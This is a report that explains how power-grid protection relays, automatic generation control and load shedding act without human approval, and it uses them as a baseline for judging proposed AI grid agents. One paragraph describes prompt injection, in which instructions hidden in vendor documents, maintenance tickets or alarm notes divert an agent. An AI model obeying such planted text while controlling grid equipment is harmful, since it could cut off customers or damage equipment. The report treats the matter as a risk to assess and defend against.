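# Existing automatic grid controls as a baseline for judging AI agent autonomy

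## How a power grid stays in balance and which controls act without a person

A power grid is the network of power stations, lines, transformers and switches that brings electricity from generators to customers. Much of its operation is automatic. Controls disconnect damaged lines, raise and lower the output of power stations and, in an emergency, cut power to whole districts, all without an operator approving each action as it happens. Researchers have begun to build AI agents that could do some of the same things. An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. A regulator or utility manager who receives a proposal to let an AI agent switch equipment on a live grid has to decide whether this would be anything new, given what automatic controls already do.

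This report compares AI agents with four existing grid controls that act without a person. A protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency and opens a circuit breaker when the measurement meets a set condition. Automatic generation control (AGC) is a central controller that adjusts generator output every few seconds. Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) disconnects blocks of customers in stages as frequency falls. A remedial action scheme (RAS) detects a predetermined condition on the grid and takes a predetermined corrective action, such as disconnecting a generator.

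### Supply, demand and frequency

A grid stores very little electricity compared with what its customers use, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. A mismatch changes the grid's frequency. Grids carry mostly alternating current, and frequency is the number of full cycles the current completes each second, normally 60 in North America (60 hertz, or Hz) and 50 in Europe. In conventional power stations, the speed of the rotating generators sets the frequency, and all the generators on one grid turn in step. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the continent's reliability standards, and its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) describes each of the continent's four main grids as a single large machine. The machine slows and frequency falls when customers draw more power than the power stations supply, and it speeds up when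 they draw less.

In steady running, frequency is the same everywhere on the grid, so a device in a substation can detect a power shortage hundreds of kilometres away without receiving a message. Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) depends on this. In most of the United States, load shedding begins at 59.5 Hz, less than 1% below normal (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, *Inertia and the Power Grid*, 2020). In Great Britain, the normal range is 49.5 to 50.5 Hz, and automatic disconnection of customers starts at 48.8 Hz (UK Energy Research Centre, *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?*, 2019).

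When a power station fails, the grid's inertia, the energy stored in its spinning machines, slows the fall in frequency. Denholm and colleagues compare this to a cyclist who stops pedalling and coasts. The remaining generators cover the missing power by giving up some of their rotational energy, which slows them down. This lasts a few seconds, long enough for governors, the speed controls on individual generators, to sense the fall and admit more steam or water. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics and do not inherently provide inertia, so frequency can fall faster on a grid that relies on them. Both kinds of grid need a response within seconds, and power electronics can respond many times faster than a steam valve. Denholm and colleagues conclude that falling inertia is manageable for most of the United States.

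Operators usually plan for such failures using a rule called N-1, which requires everything on the system to stay within limits after any single unplanned event. They therefore pay some generators, batteries and large customers to be ready to make up for the loss of the largest single source of power. They do not normally cover two large losses at once, because these are rare and backup is expensive. UKERC put Britain's bill for response and reserve at more than £270 million in 2018/19. Load shedding is for events the rule does not cover.

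### Voltage, faults and the two layers of network

Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through a line, varies from place to place. If it strays too far, it damages equipment, and generators and lines disconnect. Operators keep it in range mainly by controlling reactive power. This is the power in an alternating-current circuit that flows back and forth between the source and the magnetic and electric fields of motors, transformers and lines, doing no useful work over a full cycle. Supplying more reactive power at a location raises the voltage there, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so the generators, capacitors and coils that supply or absorb it have to be near where the voltage needs correcting. A grid can have enough generation to meet demand and still black out because voltage in one region has gone out of range.

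A fault is an unintended path for current, such as a short circuit caused by lightning striking a line or a tree touching it. Current can rise to many times its normal level, which damages equipment and lowers voltage in the surrounding area. Automatic controls respond by tripping the line, which means disconnecting it by opening the circuit breakers at its ends.

The transmission network carries bulk power over long distances at high voltage. Distribution networks bring it at lower voltage to homes and businesses, and they now also receive power from small generators such as rooftop solar panels. Different companies often run the two kinds of network. In Britain in 2019, National Grid ESO balanced the system, a sister company owned the transmission lines in England and Wales, and six companies ran most local distribution (National Grid ESO, *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019*,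 2019). The load-shedding relays were on the distribution companies' networks. They disconnected customers without human approval, but the companies could not reconnect those customers until National Grid ESO told them to.

### What control room staff do

*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) examined control-room work for the US Department of Energy. Staff watch generation, lines, reactive equipment, reserves and frequency, and step in when something moves out of limits. Their main options are to change the output of generators (redispatch), open and close switches to reconfigure the network, or adjust demand. They use switching less than they could because their software seldom includes a tool for working out which switches would help. Several of the new AI projects aim to fill this gap.

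Operators must act on some violations immediately, but they have five minutes for a severe frequency deviation and thirty for certain voltage limits. A major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms, and staff have to work out which ones matter, sometimes with several written procedures that conflict. Some of the most serious tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a career. Cassiadoro and colleagues see considerable room to automate this work, but one of their conditions for any new tool is that staff can take manual control when it malfunctions.

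### From milliseconds to minutes

Speed largely determines which control does what. Protective relays act first, detecting a fault and tripping breakers to clear it in tens of milliseconds. UFLS relays disconnect customers within a fraction of a second, or at most seconds, after frequency falls to their setting. A RAS typically acts in a fraction of a second to a few seconds, though one that relieves an overheating line can act more slowly. AGC receives data every two to six seconds and returns frequency to its target over the following minutes. People also act within minutes. NERC lists overlapping time ranges: up to 12 seconds for inertia, 10 to 60 seconds for governors and other local responses, 1 to 10 minutes for AGC and dispatchers' first manual adjustments, and 10 minutes to hours for rebuilding reserves.

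A power cut in Britain on 9 August 2019 involved most of this range of controls. Lightning struck a transmission line north of London at 4:52pm, and National Grid ESO reported that protection equipment cleared the fault in under 0.1 seconds. Several generators then dropped out. When frequency reached 48.8 Hz, relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers. Control room operators called up more generation, frequency was back at 50 Hz by 4:57pm, and all customers had power again by 5:37pm.

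### What an AI agent is

Grid companies have used computers to make decisions for decades, and the term AI covers several very different ways of doing so. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with partners in six other countries, distinguishes between these methods. Operational technology means the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes.

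The oldest kind is fixed logic. An engineer specifies the condition and the action in advance, and a working device does the same thing every time the condition arises. A reviewer can list everything the device can do. A trained model, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's demand, relies on patterns in past data instead of a rule written by an engineer. It may go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee, but it always produces the same type of output, in this case a figure in megawatts, and a person or another program decides what to do about it.

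An AI agent's sequence of actions is also not fixed in advance. Someone sets a goal, the language model picks a first step, a tool carries it out, and the model picks the next step based on the result. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, lists pursuing underspecified objectives and running without continuous human intervention among the characteristics of such systems. CISA notes that developers also usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different outputs. A reviewer who lists an agent's tools still can't predict the order in which it will use them.

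The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, a program that works on simulated networks. Given a problem such as an overloaded line or a voltage more than 5% away from normal, it queries the network, proposes a remedy, applies it, recalculates the power flows and checks for remaining violations, repeating this for up to 50 rounds. It can change generator output, curtail demand, switch lines and adjust voltage, so it has all three types of control available to a human operator. In one run it disconnected a line, found the voltage too high at two points and then reduced generator settings to bring it down. On a live grid, unlike in a simulator, each wrong attempt would have consequences for customers and equipment.

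Other designs restrict the model much more. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a model that proposes switching plans for periods when a utility cuts power to reduce wildfire risk. The plans can only open lines, not close them, and only up to a set number. They follow a fixed format that other software can check, and are meant for a human operator. Because the model doesn't carry out the plans itself, it is hardly an agent in the sense used here.

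*TwinGridShield* (2026) lists uses that lie in between: querying the energy management system (the software staff use to monitor and control the grid), summarising alarms, drawing up a redispatch or preparing a switching request. The paper also describes a weakness that a simple relay does not have. An attacker can divert an agent by hiding instructions in unvetted text that it reads, such as vendor documents, maintenance tickets and notes on alarms. This technique is known as prompt injection.

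*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a shift in power systems research from models that forecast and optimise to agents that call other programs and coordinate long workflows. Grid companies are more cautious. PJM, which operates the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, uses AI to help review applications for new connections, but its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities mainly use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance. Official advice is stricter. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and say that language models "almost certainly should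 not" make safety decisions in operational technology. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Unsupervised switching by an agent on a live grid would be an exception to this advice.

An agent built on a language model would work at the slow end of the time scale, because at every step it has to read its input, generate text and wait for its tools. That makes it too slow to clear faults. It would take over decisions that control room staff now make in minutes, while relays and load shedding kept working as they do today. Its speed would therefore be closest to a person's, even if it acted with an independence closer to a relay's.

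### Six questions to ask of any control

How new an agent is depends on its specific details, and we can identify these by asking the same six questions about a relay, a central controller or a language model.

1. What does it measure? A simple relay takes in one or two electrical quantities. An agent may take in thousands of readings and a good deal of prose, and any of these inputs can be wrong.
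2. What makes it act? The trigger can be a threshold that an engineer set years ago, a calculation that runs all the time, or a model's reading of the situation.
3. Which actions are open to it, and how large are they? Opening one line is a different matter from cutting off a city. Repetition counts too, because a control that can take a small step fifty times over may end up a long way from where it started.
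4. How fast does it act, and can a person stop it? Nobody can step in when the whole action takes a tenth of a second. Human judgement then has to go into the design and the settings beforehand.
5. What follows if it acts wrongly or fails to act, and what stands behind it? A needless trip can cut off customers, and a missed fault can destroy equipment. A backup helps only if whatever disabled the first device has not disabled the backup as well.
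6. Who approves, tests and re-approves it, and who investigates afterwards? A setting that was right when an engineer chose it can become wrong as the grid around it changes. An investigation also needs records, and an expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

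## Protective relays: deciding what to disconnect and how fast

A protective relay guards one piece of equipment, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. It can only open the circuit breakers that connect this equipment to the rest of the grid, and only under a condition that an engineer has set in advance.

A relay depends on other equipment to do its job. Current and voltage transformers scale the thousands of amps and hundreds of thousands of volts on a line down to levels the relay can measure. A battery in the substation supplies the power to open the breaker, even if the surrounding grid has lost power. On many lines, a communication link connects the relays at the two ends. Engineers call the relay and this equipment a protection system, and any part of it can fail.

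Disconnecting only the faulty equipment is difficult because a fault disturbs current and voltage over a wide area, so relays on healthy equipment detect it too. Overcurrent, distance and differential relays handle this differently.

### Overcurrent relays

An overcurrent relay measures only current. A line might run from a power station to substation A, then to substation B and on to customers, with a relay at each substation. A short circuit beyond B draws the same extra current through both relays. If both tripped at once, everyone supplied from A would lose power, even though the fault is beyond B. Engineers prevent this by giving the relays different delays.

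The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets technical standards, defines a widely used rule for the delay, called the standard inverse curve:

t = TMS × 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

Here t is the delay in seconds, I is the current the relay measures, and Is is the set current, above which the relay starts timing. TMS, the time multiplier setting, scales the delay at every current. The delay gets shorter as the current increases. With a multiplier of 0.1, the relay trips after about 1 second at twice the set current and after 0.3 seconds at ten times the set current.

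Suppose the relays at A and B have the same set current and the fault draws ten times as much. The fraction is then 0.14 / (10^0.02 − 1), or about 2.97. The relay at B has a multiplier of 0.1 and trips after 0.30 seconds. The relay at A has a multiplier of 0.2 and would trip after 0.59 seconds. B's breaker opens first, the fault current stops, and the relay at A resets before it trips. If the relay or breaker at B fails, A trips about 0.3 seconds after B would have. More customers lose power, but A clears the fault without needing any message from B.

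The gap between the two delays has to cover the time B's breaker takes to open, the timing errors of both relays and a safety margin. The gap shrinks as current rises, to 0.23 seconds at twenty times the set current, so engineers check the settings against the largest fault current they expect. Each further relay towards the power station needs an additional delay, so the longest delays are where fault currents are highest.

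Relay settings can also go out of date, because a new line or power station changes the current that a fault draws. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries connect through power electronics that limit their current to little more than its normal level, so a fault on a grid that relies on them can look like heavy demand. NERC's *Coordination of Protection Systems for Performance During Faults*, a North American reliability standard, requires owners to restudy the coordination of their relays at least every six years, or else to track fault currents and restudy when these have moved by 15% or more.

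### Distance relays and backup zones

Grading by time works best where power flows in one direction. On a transmission network, current can reach a fault from both ends of a line, and the amount of current depends on which power stations are running. Many transmission lines therefore have distance relays, which measure voltage as well as current.

A distance relay divides voltage by current to calculate impedance, measured in ohms, which during a short circuit indicates how much line lies between the relay and the fault. A 345-kilovolt (kV) line that is 100 km long, with an impedance of 0.3 ohms per kilometre, has a total impedance of 30 ohms, so a short circuit halfway along gives a reading of about 15 ohms. In ordinary use, the voltage between each conductor and earth is 199 kV, so a current of 1,000 amps gives a reading of 199 ohms, far larger than any fault on the line would produce.

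Engineers divide the relay's reach into zones, each with its own delay:

- Zone 1 covers about the first 80% of the line, here 24 ohms, and trips without deliberate delay. It stops short of the far end because a small measuring error could otherwise trip the line for a fault on the next one.
- Zone 2 reaches past the far end, to about 36 ohms here, and waits 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. It covers the last fifth of the line and leaves the next substation time to clear its own faults.
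- Zone 3 reaches to the end of the next line and waits a second or more. If the next line is 200 km long, zone 3 has to reach about 100 ohms.

Where a communication link joins the two ends of the line, the relays can exchange signals and clear a fault in the last fifth of the line without waiting for zone 2. Zone 3 needs no link. It is a valuable backup when everything at the next substation has failed, possibly including the battery that supplies all the relays in the building. But the further zone 3 reaches, the harder it is to distinguish a distant fault from a very heavy load.

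Owners also install a local backup in case a breaker fails to open. If current is still flowing a fraction of a second after a relay signals the breaker to trip, a breaker-failure relay opens all the neighbouring breakers. This disconnects more equipment than the fault required, though usually less than zone 3 would.

### Differential relays

A differential relay compares the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it. In a healthy line or generator, the two are almost equal. If 800 amps enter one end of a line and 800 leave the other, the difference is zero, and it stays close to zero when a fault somewhere else pushes the current up to 8,000. If 5,000 amps flow in from one end and 3,000 from the other, 8,000 amps are flowing into a fault on the line, and the relay trips at once.

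A differential relay is very selective because it responds only to faults between its two measuring points, so it provides no backup for faults elsewhere. Current transformers never match exactly and can distort measurements badly during a large fault nearby, so engineers usually set the relay to trip only when the difference between the measured currents exceeds a set percentage of the current passing through. When an operator switches on a power transformer, it briefly draws a large current on one side only, which looks like an internal fault. Relays detect the characteristic distortion of this current and block the trip.

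### Dependability, security and voting

Engineers judge protection by its dependability, the likelihood that it acts when it should, and its security, the likelihood that it does not act when it shouldn't. Security in this sense is unrelated to cybersecurity. A more sensitive setting usually improves dependability but reduces security.

Adding relays involves a similar trade-off. Suppose each relay misses 1% of the faults it should clear and trips wrongly in 1% of the disturbances it should ignore, and that the relays' errors are independent. If either of two relays can open the breaker, a fault is missed only when both fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. A wrong trip requires an error by only one relay, so its probability almost doubles, to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. If both relays must agree to open the breaker, the two probabilities are swapped. With three relays and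 a majority vote, each type of error requires at least two relays to be wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

| Arrangement | Wrong trips, independent errors | Missed trips, independent errors | Missed trips if one error in ten is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 1.9% |
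| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.12% |

In the last column, the relays no longer fail independently. Each relay still misses 1% of faults, but a tenth of these misses now come from a cause that disables all the relays at once. Majority voting then misses four times as many faults as it would if the relays failed independently, and the either-of-two arrangement about eleven times as many. Adding more relays doesn't help much, because the shared cause alone disables all of them in 0.1% of faults. If every error had a shared cause, all four arrangements would miss 1% of faults, and the extra relays would have no benefit. The same arithmetic applies when several copies of one AI model check each other's work.

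Owners of important transmission lines commonly install two complete protection systems and let either one trip the line. They accept more unnecessary trips so that very few faults are missed. This is reasonable when the grid can survive losing any one line, while a fault that isn't cleared can destroy equipment and drag down voltage across a region. To keep the two systems independent, owners buy relays that come from different manufacturers or work on different principles, and give them separate batteries and current transformers. These measures don't help if an engineer calculates the settings for both systems from the same incorrect model of the grid.

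Shared settings can also cause protection to fail at thousands of sites at once, as happened with relays on small generators in Britain in 2019 and with overvoltage settings in Spain in 2025.

### How North America counts and corrects mistakes

The *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, one of six regional bodies that oversee reliability under NERC, quotes NERC's definition of a misoperation as a failure of a "Composite Protection System to operate as intended for protection purposes." "Composite" means all the protection on a piece of equipment taken together, so if one of two relays on a line fails and the other trips the line on time, the failure doesn't count as a misoperation.

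The definition covers three kinds of failure: failing to trip, tripping too slowly and tripping unnecessarily. Each can happen during a fault or without one. If a relay trips a healthy line because of a fault on the line next to it, that counts as an unnecessary trip during a fault. Texas RE, the regional body for most of Texas, notes that a trip staff cause while maintaining or testing equipment on site is not a misoperation.

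NERC's *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction* standard (PRC-004) requires the owners of lines and power stations to find and fix the causes of protection misoperations. When a breaker opens, the owner has 120 days to determine whether its protection misoperated. After identifying the cause of a misoperation, the owner has 60 days to draw up a corrective plan and consider whether the same problem exists at its other sites, or to explain why no correction is possible or useful. The review also covers correct trips, because the owner can't know a trip was correct without checking it.

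ReliabilityFirst found that owners who eventually discover the cause of a misoperation sometimes forget to update their report. It also found that rushing equipment back into service leads to repeat misoperations, because crews have not yet worked out what went wrong. In Texas, owners had completed or begun corrective action for about 70% of the misoperations of 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026).

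NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 protection system operations across North America in 2024, a rate of 5.6%. The rate was 6.4% in 2020 and 6.3% in 2023, and NERC considers the fall statistically significant. Regional rates in 2024 ranged from under 5% in Texas, the Southeast and the West to just over 12% in the Northeast.

Newer regional figures are mixed. The misoperation rate in Texas rose from 4.6% in 2024 to 6.0% in 2025. MRO's *2026 Regional Summer Assessment* (2026), which covers the centre of the continent from Saskatchewan and Manitoba southwards, reports 198 misoperations in 3,127 operations for 2025. This rate of 6.3% is slightly higher than the year before but well below the 8% or more of 2021 to 2023. For the western grid, WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) reports 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the last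 quarter of 2025, or 4.3%, which WECC rates as favourable. The previous quarter's rate was 3.4% (41 in 1,208).

### What goes wrong

Unnecessary trips are by far the largest category of reported misoperations, according to *NERC MISOPS*, a study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy. One would expect this from the preference for dependability. The study also found that most misoperations involve line protection. In the western figures for late 2025, only six of the 53 misoperations were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault, but that was more than in a typical quarter. WECC singled them out for further investigation because they leave the fault on the system for longer than planned, until remote protection clears it.

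Human error causes a large share of misoperations. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) attributes 41% of misoperations in the West to wrong settings and 14% to relay failures. Human error accounts for 57% when mistakes in logic, in design and in how staff left equipment after working on it are added to wrong settings. The comparable share was 49% in MRO's region in the summer of 2025. In ReliabilityFirst's region, around the Great Lakes and the mid-Atlantic, it was 39% over five years, and equipment failures were more common, at 44%.

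Western misoperations from wrong settings rose by 60%, from 55 in 2023 to 88 in 2024. WECC suggests that unfamiliar new relays and the departure of experienced engineers may be responsible. Every western misoperation in 2024 that came from an error in settings, logic or design occurred on a microprocessor relay. Microprocessor relays are now widespread and receive most new settings, so this doesn't show that older relays were better, but it does show that reliable hardware can still misoperate because of the instructions people give it.

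Maintenance can leave behind simple errors. ReliabilityFirst lists test switches left open, wires in the wrong place and settings loaded into the wrong relay. In 2024, an error of this kind stopped protection from disconnecting a generator during a fault on a 345 kV connection. The failure scored 0.94 on NERC's impact scale, which runs from about 0.3 to 1, because the fault could have damaged the generator.

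In Texas, 17% of misoperations in 2025 had no known cause, and the number was rising. Such cases are likely to recur because nobody knows what to fix. A working group of protection engineers at NERC (2026) planned to publish its first annual analysis of individual misoperations by the end of 2026, so that engineers could learn from more than the misoperation rate.

### What the rate hides

The misoperation rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of times protection operated. It excludes the far more numerous occasions when relays measured a disturbance elsewhere and correctly did nothing. A rate of 5.6% therefore does not mean that a relay is wrong 5.6% of the time, or that a given line has a 5.6% chance of tripping by mistake in a year.

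Weather also affects the misoperation rate. Storms cause faults, and the correct trips that follow increase the denominator. MRO points out that the number of misoperations without a fault does not vary with the number of correct operations, so they raise the rate more in a quiet year. ReliabilityFirst sees higher rates in autumn and winter for the same reason, since lightning and vegetation cause fewer faults then.

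Most of the improvement in North America's misoperation rate between 2023 and 2024 came from an increase in total operations, the rate's denominator. Misoperations fell by only 3%, while total operations rose by 8%. If operations had stayed at their 2023 level, the 2024 rate would have been 6.1% instead of 5.6%.

Dividing the number of misoperations by the amount of equipment avoids this problem. WECC compares misoperations with the number of circuits, transformers and converters at each voltage. Its figures work out to roughly one misoperation a year for every 38 pieces of equipment. This rate is a better guide to how often an owner will have to deal with a misoperation, but it doesn't measure how much harm the misoperation will do.

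The main misoperation rate does not measure how severe disturbances are. In the quarter when WECC reported a favourable rate of 4.3%, it also had the most severe disturbance on its five-year chart, with losses of transmission, generation and customer demand. The misoperation indicator stayed green that quarter, whether or not protection contributed to the disturbance.

### Why several percent is tolerable

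A power grid can tolerate a relay error rate of around 5%, which would be alarming for aircraft brakes, mainly because other safeguards limit the harm from each error. An unnecessary trip usually removes one line or transformer, and the N-1 rule already requires the grid to withstand that loss. A missed trip leaves a dangerous fault in place, but breaker-failure relays and remote zones provide backup.

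In the western figures, six of 1,223 operations were failures or slow trips, which is about one in 200. If the remote backup also failed one time in 200, and independently, both would fail together about once in 40,000 operations, or once in eight or nine years at the West's recent pace. The calculation is only an illustration, and shared causes would make joint failures more frequent. But it explains why engineers can accept primary protection that is far from perfect.

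The wider record mostly supports this. NERC found that the North American grid performed reliably in 2025 (American Public Power Association, 2026). Bernhagen reports in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* that misoperations were not among the top regional risks in MRO's assessment for 2025.

Misoperations still often contribute to larger disturbances, in which one fault leads to several outages. NERC found them in 34 of the 60 transmission events that met its reporting criteria in 2024, or 57%, down from 66% the year before. This figure somewhat overstates their role, because an event typically qualifies when three or more pieces of equipment go out of service contrary to design, and misoperations are one of the main causes of that.

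The developer of an AI agent with a 5% error rate can't therefore claim it is as safe as a relay. The comparison would hold only if each of the agent's errors were as limited as the loss of one line and something independent was in place to correct it.

### The blackout of August 2003

The blackout in the northeastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003 shows what happens when the conditions that make unnecessary trips tolerable no longer hold. It cut off power to about 50 million people. A joint US–Canadian task force investigated and published its final report in April 2004.

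The trouble began in northern Ohio, where three 345 kV lines sagged into trees and tripped between 3:05 and 3:42pm. These trips were correct, since each line had a real fault. The control room's alarm software had stopped working about an hour earlier, and the local utility's operators didn't realise how weak their system had become. The power that the three lines had carried moved to the 138 kV network, which was not built for it, and lines there began to fail one after another.

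This pushed more and more power onto another 345 kV line, from the Sammis power station to the Star substation. At 4:05:57pm, a zone 3 relay at Sammis tripped the line. Very high current and low voltage had brought the ratio of voltage to current within the relay's reach, even though the line had no fault.

Suppose that voltage on the 345 kV line in the earlier example drops to 85% of normal and current climbs from 1,000 to 3,000 amps. The relay's reading falls from 199 ohms to 56, well under the 100 ohms that zone 3 needs to cover the next line. Relays also use the angle between voltage and current to tell load from faults. Ordinary demand draws current that rises and falls nearly in step with voltage, whereas fault current lags by almost a quarter of a cycle. The zone is therefore usually a circle that reaches furthest at the angle typical of a fault. At an angle of 30 degrees, typical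 of heavy demand, a zone with a maximum reach of 100 ohms extends to about 57. A reading of 56 ohms is just inside, so the relay trips after its delay. At Sammis, a heavy flow of reactive power made a trip more likely by shifting the angle towards that of a fault.

The relay at Sammis measured correctly and applied the rule an engineer had given it, so a workbench test would have found nothing wrong. But the rule didn't fit the conditions that afternoon. Under today's definition, the event would most naturally count as an unnecessary trip without a fault.

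The loss of Sammis–Star set off the uncontrolled part of the collapse. Power that could no longer reach northern Ohio from the east flowed instead through lines to the west and through Michigan, overloading them. More relays, on zone 3 or long-reach zone 2 settings, tripped lines that were carrying heavy load at low voltage. By 4:13pm most of the cascade was over. The task force called these relays the common mode of failure that accelerated the cascade's spread. They were in different substations and belonged to different companies, but their owners had set them on the same principle, and the same stress triggered them within minutes of each other.

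The task force put most of the blame on overgrown trees, a broken alarm system and operators who lacked a clear picture of their grid. These failures, not the relays, had caused the weakness. It also concluded that, before Sammis–Star tripped, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout. But the relays took away time that operators might have used to reduce the flow, since a line can usually carry a moderate overload for some minutes before it overheats. The task force found that once the zone 2 and zone 3 trips had begun to spread, neither operators nor other automatic controls could have stopped them.

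### The loadability rule

In 2004, NERC asked owners to check the zone 3 relays on their lines of 230 kV and above, and to change any that could trip on load in an extreme emergency. Abolishing zone 3 would have removed the backup it provides when an entire substation fails. Federal regulators approved a permanent standard, PRC-023, in 2010, by which time such standards were legally binding. A presentation by WIRAB (2026), a body that advises on the reliability of the western grid, traces the system of mandatory standards to the 2003 blackout and the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

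PRC-023 requires relay settings that allow operators to act while still detecting every fault the relays are meant to clear. Under its basic test, a line relay must not trip at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating for a loading period of about four hours. Engineers calculate this with voltage at 85% of normal and current lagging by 30 degrees. If the example line is rated at 2,000 amps, the test current is 3,000 amps and the reading is again 56 ohms. The zone 3 relay reaches 57 ohms at that angle, so it would trip and fails the test by about one ohm.

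To comply, the relay's owner can, for example, shorten its reach and rely on better local backup at the next substation, or program it to ignore the range of readings that heavy load produces. Either change needs a new study, because a setting that ignores more load may also miss a distant fault in which an electric arc or a tree limits the current.

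## Automatic generation control: correcting output every few seconds

Automatic generation control (AGC), a program in the control centre, recalculates every few seconds how far its part of the grid is from balance. It works all the time, whereas a protective relay may go for years without opening a breaker.

### Governors, AGC and dispatchers

Governors, the speed controls on individual generators, act before AGC does. A setting called droop determines how strongly each one responds. With a typical droop of 5%, a 5% fall in frequency (3 Hz on a 60 Hz grid) calls for the generator's full output, and a smaller fall calls for a proportional share. A 0.06 Hz drop therefore calls for 10 MW more from a 500 MW generator. Governors also have a deadband, a range of small deviations that produce no response. If the deadband is 0.036 Hz and only the part of the drop beyond it counts, the same generator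 adds about 4 MW. A generator already at full output cannot add any more.

Governors stop a fall in frequency but don't reverse it, because their extra output lasts only while frequency stays low. According to NERC, losing 1,000 MW of generation leaves frequency about 0.05 Hz low on the large eastern grid and 0.15 Hz low in Texas. AGC then replaces the missing power and restores frequency. Dispatchers, working more slowly, start power stations, trade with neighbours and change schedules so that the generators under AGC can return to the middle of their range and have room to respond again.

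Great Britain has traditionally not used AGC in this sense. Generators and batteries there respond automatically to changes in frequency, although some delivered less than promised in August 2019. Control room staff then instruct individual units to bring frequency back to 50 Hz. Britain is a single balancing area with only direct-current links to its neighbours, so it has less need for a controller that also keeps cross-border flows on schedule.

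### Area control error

On most of the North American grid, dozens of organisations known as balancing authorities share the work. Each one balances its own area and meters the tie-lines, the lines that connect it to its neighbours. Frequency alone can't show which area is at fault, because it is the same everywhere. Each area therefore calculates its area control error (ACE), in megawatts. Leaving out a small correction for meter errors, the formula is:

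ACE = (NIa − NIs) − 10B(Fa − Fs)

NIa is the actual net interchange, the power leaving the area over its tie-lines minus the power entering. NIs is the net interchange the area has scheduled with its neighbours. Fa and Fs are the actual and scheduled frequencies. B, the frequency bias, is the area's expected contribution when frequency changes, in megawatts per 0.1 Hz. It is negative because output should rise when frequency falls. The 10 converts B to megawatts per hertz. A negative ACE means the area is generating too little.

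Suppose an area has agreed to export 500 MW but is exporting 450. Frequency is 59.98 Hz instead of 60, and the bias is −100 MW per 0.1 Hz.

ACE = (450 − 500) − 10 × (−100) × (59.98 − 60.00) = −50 − 20 = −70 MW

The area is exporting 50 MW less than scheduled and has to supply another 20 MW to help raise the grid's frequency, so its generators should produce 70 MW more.

The bias prevents AGC from reversing the governors' response. If a power station fails in a neighbouring area and frequency falls by 0.05 Hz, governors in this area might add 50 MW, raising an export of 500 MW to 550 MW. Based on interchange alone, AGC would treat the extra 50 MW as a surplus and cut output while the grid was short of power. The frequency term cancels the surplus, so ACE stays at zero. In the neighbouring area, ACE falls sharply and AGC replaces the lost power there. Each area can therefore calculate its share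 of the correction from its own measurements. The cancellation is exact only if the bias matches the area's actual response to frequency changes. NERC cites early research which found that a bias somewhat too large does less harm than one too small.

The formula also provides a check on the whole grid. One area's export is another's import, so the interchange terms cancel when engineers add up every area's ACE, and the total depends only on the frequency error. If frequency is low, the total has to be negative.

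### From one number to many power stations

ACE jumps from one reading to the next as customers switch things on and off. AGC software smooths the signal first, because responding to every jump would wear out valves and turbines without improving the balance. It then divides the remaining error among the generators their owners have enrolled, usually in preset shares, and sends each one either a target in megawatts or a pulse to raise or lower output.

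Generators can't change output instantly. Suppose 70 MW is still missing after smoothing and three power stations are taking part. A hydroelectric station with a 30% share has to add 21 MW, which takes 21 seconds at 60 MW a minute. A gas-fired station with a 50% share has to add 35 MW, which takes three and a half minutes at 10 MW a minute. A coal-fired station with a 20% share has to add 14 MW, which takes just as long at 4 MW a minute. The software keeps its orders within these ramp rates and within the range each owner has offered. If the gas-fired station can add only 20 MW, the remaining 15 MW must come from the other two stations or wait for a dispatcher.

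A few seconds later, the software calculates ACE again from new measurements. If the coal station has not changed its output, the new figure still includes the shortfall, and the next orders reflect it. AGC can therefore tolerate generators that respond imperfectly. PSC Consulting's *Automatic Generation Control* (2018) advises tuning AGC's settings periodically, because orders of the wrong size, or too many of them, can make output swing back and forth.

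### What limits AGC

AGC can only raise or lower the output of enrolled generators. It can't open a line or disconnect a customer. Its worst possible error is to drive all of those generators to one end of their range. Operators decide in advance how much capacity to set aside for it.

AGC should stop when its data are bad, and AGC software commonly suspends itself when an essential measurement disappears. NERC's *BAL-005-1*, the current standard on calculating ACE, requires balancing authorities to show their operators when data are missing or invalid. It also requires the frequency meter to be accurate to 0.001 Hz and to work at least 99.95% of the time, which allows about four and a half hours of outage a year.

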